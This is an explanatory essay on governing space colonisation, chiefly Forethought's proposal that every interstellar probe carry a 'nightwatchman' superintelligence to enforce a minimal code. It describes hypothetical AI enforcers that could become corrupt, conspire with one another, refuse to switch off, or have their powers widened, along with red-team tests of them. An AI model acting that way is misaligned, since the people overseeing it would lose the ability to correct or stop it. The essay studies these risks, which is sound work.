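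Dai finally suggested allocating rights to everything before anyone left home. If those rights were perfectly secure, each colonist could settle its share at its own pace. Hanson had not modelled this case, in which behaviour would depend on what colonists wanted and not on selection alone. The exchange suggests that enforcers have little chance once a violator is well ahead, but it leaves open whether they could stop one at launch.

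### Colonists built to obey

In a note to his 2004 essay, Bostrom wrote that he thought holding a singleton together over cosmic distances and millions of years was "at root a technical problem". The singleton could give every coloniser a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including one that required colonisers to pass the same desire on to their descendants. As technology improved, the singleton would require stricter checks before anyone reproduced or launched a probe, so that the chance of defection approached zero. It could also postpone widespread settlement until it had the technology to guarantee its own stability.

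A falling chance of defection may not be enough, because the number of colonies also grows. If each generation has ten times as many colonies as the last, each colony's chance of defecting must fall more than tenfold per generation for the number of defectors to fall. Technology cannot keep improving forever, which is a good reason to wait to send out colonies until the checks are nearly as good as they can get.

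Waiting might shrink settlers' eventual territory very little. If they could reach galaxies 10 billion light-years away, leaving 1,000 years later would reduce it by about three parts in ten million. In two cases of Hanson's model, even colonists who wanted only to stay in the race should wait to launch seeds until growth at home had slowed.

But everybody would have to wait, because a single group that left early with unrestrained probes would become Hanson's sooners. A singleton or a treaty would therefore have to control every launch site in the solar system first. Some writers also consider delay a danger in itself. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* responds to Phil Torres's warning that settling space could lead to a war of all against all. It calls this picture largely flawed and warns that taking such arguments too seriously could delay or prevent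 human flourishing in space.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 forecast, has since suggested sending an enforcer along with the colonists. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which it offers as a recommendation, not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario's supplement on space governance mentions that probes bound for other stars might have to carry a "nightwatchman" superintelligence to stop the colony from seizing resources that belonged to others.

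In August 2026 the research organisation Forethought developed this remark into a fuller plan in *A nightwatchman on every probe*. The paper takes the name from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens.

Forethought argues that a distant capital could not enforce the rules. It cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Nearby galaxies would also have little reason to punish an aggressor when they could stay home and strengthen their own defences.

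Every probe leaving the solar system would therefore carry a nightwatchman. Once a colony was established, the nightwatchman would keep enough power to win any conflict there (a decisive strategic advantage). To do so, it might have to monitor heavy industry and make sure that any new superintelligence either shared its goals or could not interfere with it. Probes could leave the colony only if they carried a copy of the nightwatchman and followed rules against wasteful racing. The nightwatchman would also stop anyone from creating suffering on an astronomical scale or doing anything that could destroy the universe. The colonists would govern themselves in all other matters.

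The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run computers that produce as much happiness as possible, which is what Andy in the Andromeda galaxy wants. In return, Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the bargain for about two million years before he finds out. A nightwatchman in each place could make both keep their promises. It might also collect taxes for shared purposes such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

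Forethought would exempt slow probes and those that cannot replicate from the rule, but nobody yet knows exactly which probes to exempt. The first nightwatchman must be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for territory or trigger a universal disaster. A colony that started without one might outrun or overpower any nightwatchman sent later.

### Harms that strong borders cannot stop

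Defence dominance would protect each colony from its neighbours, but Forethought identifies three harms it would not prevent. The first is a race for unclaimed territory, in which colonists use up resources to arrive sooner and locusts have an advantage. Forethought is unsure how much the race would waste, because nobody knows how quickly engineers could turn a star's energy into faster probes.

A reckless or suicidal colony might also destroy everyone else. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) lists ten kinds of threat to a civilisation spread across a galaxy and guesses that at least as many remain undiscovered. Vacuum decay is the clearest case, since the destruction would spread at about the speed of light and arrive without warning.

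Stone's *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that 100 billion settled star systems would go through 100 billion centuries of this risk every century. If each system had a one in a trillion chance per century of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 10 per cent per century and 63 per cent over a thousand years.

The third harm is mass suffering. A cruel colony could cause far more of it than factory farming does today, and if defence was strong enough, outsiders couldn't intervene. Stone thinks the most likely motive for destroying a galaxy would be to end suffering on this scale, so one colony's cruelty could endanger all the others.

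A commenter on Stone's 2025 post questions how real the second harm is, arguing that a civilisation that can collect most of a star's energy would be almost invulnerable unless present physics is deeply wrong. Stone puts the probability that such risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 per cent, "depending on the day". The other two harms do not depend on undiscovered physics.

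### How reliable is reliable enough?

Forethought first asks for 100 per cent reliability, then explains in a footnote that the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, should be far below one. If each of N colonies has an independent chance p that its nightwatchman will ever fail, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

which is about 1 − e^(−pN) when p is small. Forethought mentions billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, or at least 10¹⁵ colonies if people settle them all.

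| Chance that a colony's nightwatchman ever fails | At least one failure among 10⁹ colonies | At least one failure among 10¹⁵ colonies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁶ | Practically certain | Practically certain |
| 1 in 10⁹ | 63 per cent | Practically certain |
| 1 in 10¹¹ | 1 per cent | Practically certain |
| 1 in 10¹⁷ | 1 in 100 million | 1 per cent |

These are chances over a nightwatchman's whole working life. If a billion nightwatchmen served for 100 billion years, keeping the chance of any failure to 1 per cent would require each to have only about a 1 in 10²² chance of failing in any year. Error-correcting codes might preserve a stored instruction that reliably. But a nightwatchman also has to make judgements, such as whether a large machine is a telescope or a weapon, and error correction cannot ensure that those are right.

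Some failures would matter much more than others. A colony that escaped supervision in the middle of settled territory might find every nearby star already occupied and guarded. A colony that escaped at the frontier could start a lineage that nobody could catch. If anyone could trigger vacuum decay, a single failure anywhere might destroy everything within reach.

### One design or many?

The table assumes that nightwatchmen fail independently, but identical copies would not. Forethought warns that a bug in a shared design could put every colony at risk at once, because each nightwatchman would be more powerful than the colony it watched. Using several very different designs would reduce this danger but make it more likely that at least one was flawed.

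Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If every nightwatchman shares one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all have the flaw. With ten independent designs, each guarding a tenth of the colonies, there is almost no chance that all ten are flawed, but nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one is. Ten designs are safer if the flaw would make nightwatchmen oppress their colonies, because most colonies would escape, but a single design is safer if the flaw would let somebody destroy the universe.

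Engineers might avoid part of this trade-off by putting three different designs in each colony and requiring two to agree. If the flaws were independent, two or more of the three would be flawed only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But as with the divided control that people could use on Earth, the same civilisation would build all three, so they might share a misunderstanding of the rules. The three superintelligences might also fight one another or conspire.

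### What the nightwatchman would have to see

Forethought accepts that surveillance would probably be extensive. The nightwatchman would have to detect attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft or disable the nightwatchman itself, and might have to monitor every large industrial site in the star system. Forethought compares this with Bostrom's freedom tags, but hopes that monitoring each individual won't be necessary.

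That hope seems most reasonable for the rules against racing and destroying the universe, if both activities require large machines. Preventing mass suffering would be more intrusive, because suffering minds might run on ordinary computers. Forethought notes that, from space, a computer running happy minds would look much like one running copies of Earl. The nightwatchman might therefore have to inspect the minds themselves. Somebody would also have to define the suffering that the code forbids, and the AI 2040 supplement suggests that even advanced AI might need to think hard about where to draw such lines.

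Enforcement could be stricter for some rules than for others. Forethought would tolerate a few people avoiding their galactic taxes if that allowed more privacy, but would want extremely robust surveillance to prevent vacuum decay.

### Updating the code

Forethought calls its own plan a lock-in event. If the code forbids too much and is hard to change, it could prevent moral and social progress. If it forbids too little or is easy to change, dangerous colonists will get around it or rewrite it. Forethought thinks a short code may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe, and wants people to reflect carefully before settling on a final version.

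Even a short code that protects property would also preserve whatever division of property exists when the probes leave. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that people who are rich when advanced AI arrives could buy other people's galaxies and keep them forever. It compares this with Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few owners.

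The critic would forbid people to sell their shares of space, or leave most of space for later generations to allocate. The AI 2040 supplement itself considers distributing a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. A commenter points out that people could claim more in the later rounds by cloning themselves. The critic replies that all of an agent's clones should count as one claimant, which would again require someone to track lineages.

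All nightwatchmen would change their policy when legitimate authorities sent an update, for example after everyone voted for a new prohibition or scientists discovered a new way to destroy the universe. If the furthest voters lived a million light-years from the centre, a proposal would take a million years to reach them, their votes another million to return, and the result a third million to go out. While the result spread, colonies that had heard it would live under different rules from those that had not. Forged updates would be as dangerous as forged orders to Shulman's probes.

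The expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant settlements beyond the reach of any message. Forethought does not expect this loss of contact to matter much for scientific discoveries, because it thinks people will probably know which disasters are possible before they leave the solar system. The loss matters more for moral progress, since the most distant settlements would have to keep the last code they received.

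### Switching the nightwatchmen off

Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers have claimed every reachable star and, ideally, galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, so that a disaster in one could no longer spread to the rest. Another commenter on Stone's 2025 post says our Local Group, which includes the Milky Way and Andromeda, will be cut off from the rest of the universe in 100 to 150 billion years.

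Forethought argues that most lives might come after surveillance is shut off. If civilisation lasted for 100 trillion years, 150 billion years of surveillance would cover only 0.15 per cent of that time. If people stayed dormant for most of the supervised period, even fewer lives would be lived under surveillance.

The shut-off would limit lock-in, but it would also end the protection against mass suffering, as Forethought acknowledges. Galaxies within the same group could still harm one another. As with a treaty bot's expiry date, the strongest colonists might prepare to take over as the shut-off approached. A corrupted nightwatchman might also stay on, and nobody in its colony could force it to switch off.

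### Weaker alternatives

Stone considers ways to avoid putting an unbeatable AI in every colony. One is to cap each civilisation's resources below what it would need to cause a universal disaster, and allow only an enforcer to exceed the cap. The cap would not prevent disasters that take little energy, and civilisations might secretly pool their resources. Stone also worries that the enforcer could become corrupt or cause the disaster.

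Neighbouring civilisations could enforce the limit together, but a few might decide it was foolish and pool their resources. Stone also quotes Jacob Watts's idea of a monitoring system that would delete everything irrelevant and alert others to danger, but have little power of its own. This would intrude less than a nightwatchman. It could work against a weapon that takes centuries to build, but help from other stars would come too late to stop one that takes a month.

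Enforcement might also matter less if advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, or at least agree not to risk destroying everything. Stone considers this one of the strongest reasons for optimism. It is a weaker reason in the case of a locust, because understanding other people's values would not by itself change the locust's own.

### Speeds, physics and proof

Engineers could make the dispute about racing much clearer by working out how fast probes can go and how much energy extra speed requires. Accelerating a probe to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram as accelerating it to 99 per cent, and makes it only 0.9 per cent faster. A locust might still use the extra energy. If nobody can turn a star's energy into probes quickly enough to gain even this much speed, racing will waste little and the code may not need to forbid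 it.

Enforcement also depends on the relative strength of attack and defence. If defence is much stronger, colonies have less to fear from one another, but they also have less chance of stopping a rogue neighbour, so a nightwatchman has to arrive with the first settlers. If attack is stronger, neighbours might be able to intervene, but at the risk of constant war. Any aliens would complicate both cases, because their probes would carry no nightwatchmen.

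Physicists may eventually learn whether vacuum decay, in which the universe falls into a lower energy state, is possible. *Destroying the universe* estimates a 70 per cent chance that it is possible in principle, but concludes that people probably could not trigger it deliberately through the Higgs field, the only mechanism the paper examines. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that it could be triggered deliberately at all. If physicists ruled out every disaster of this kind, an occasional enforcement failure would no longer threaten everyone, and the nightwatchmen could be far less intrusive.

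The hardest part is showing that anyone can build such an enforcer. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification, will eventually provide those guarantees.

Testing alone could not show that the nightwatchmen were reliable enough. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 billion would fail, engineers would need about 300 billion independent trials without a failure. They would have to rely on proof instead, and people would still have to be sure that the specification described property, danger and suffering correctly.

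Trials could at least reveal mistakes in the specification before they spread. A reader of the proposal on the EA Forum suggests increasing each person's resources tenfold at a time within the solar system and studying what goes wrong after each step. It would take about nine steps to give everyone a full share of the Sun's energy. At each step, engineers could put nightwatchmen in isolated settlements and pay skilled teams to try to smuggle out a probe, hide a banned experiment or widen the nightwatchmen's powers. If any team succeeded, people could still switch the nightwatchmen off and postpone the launch.
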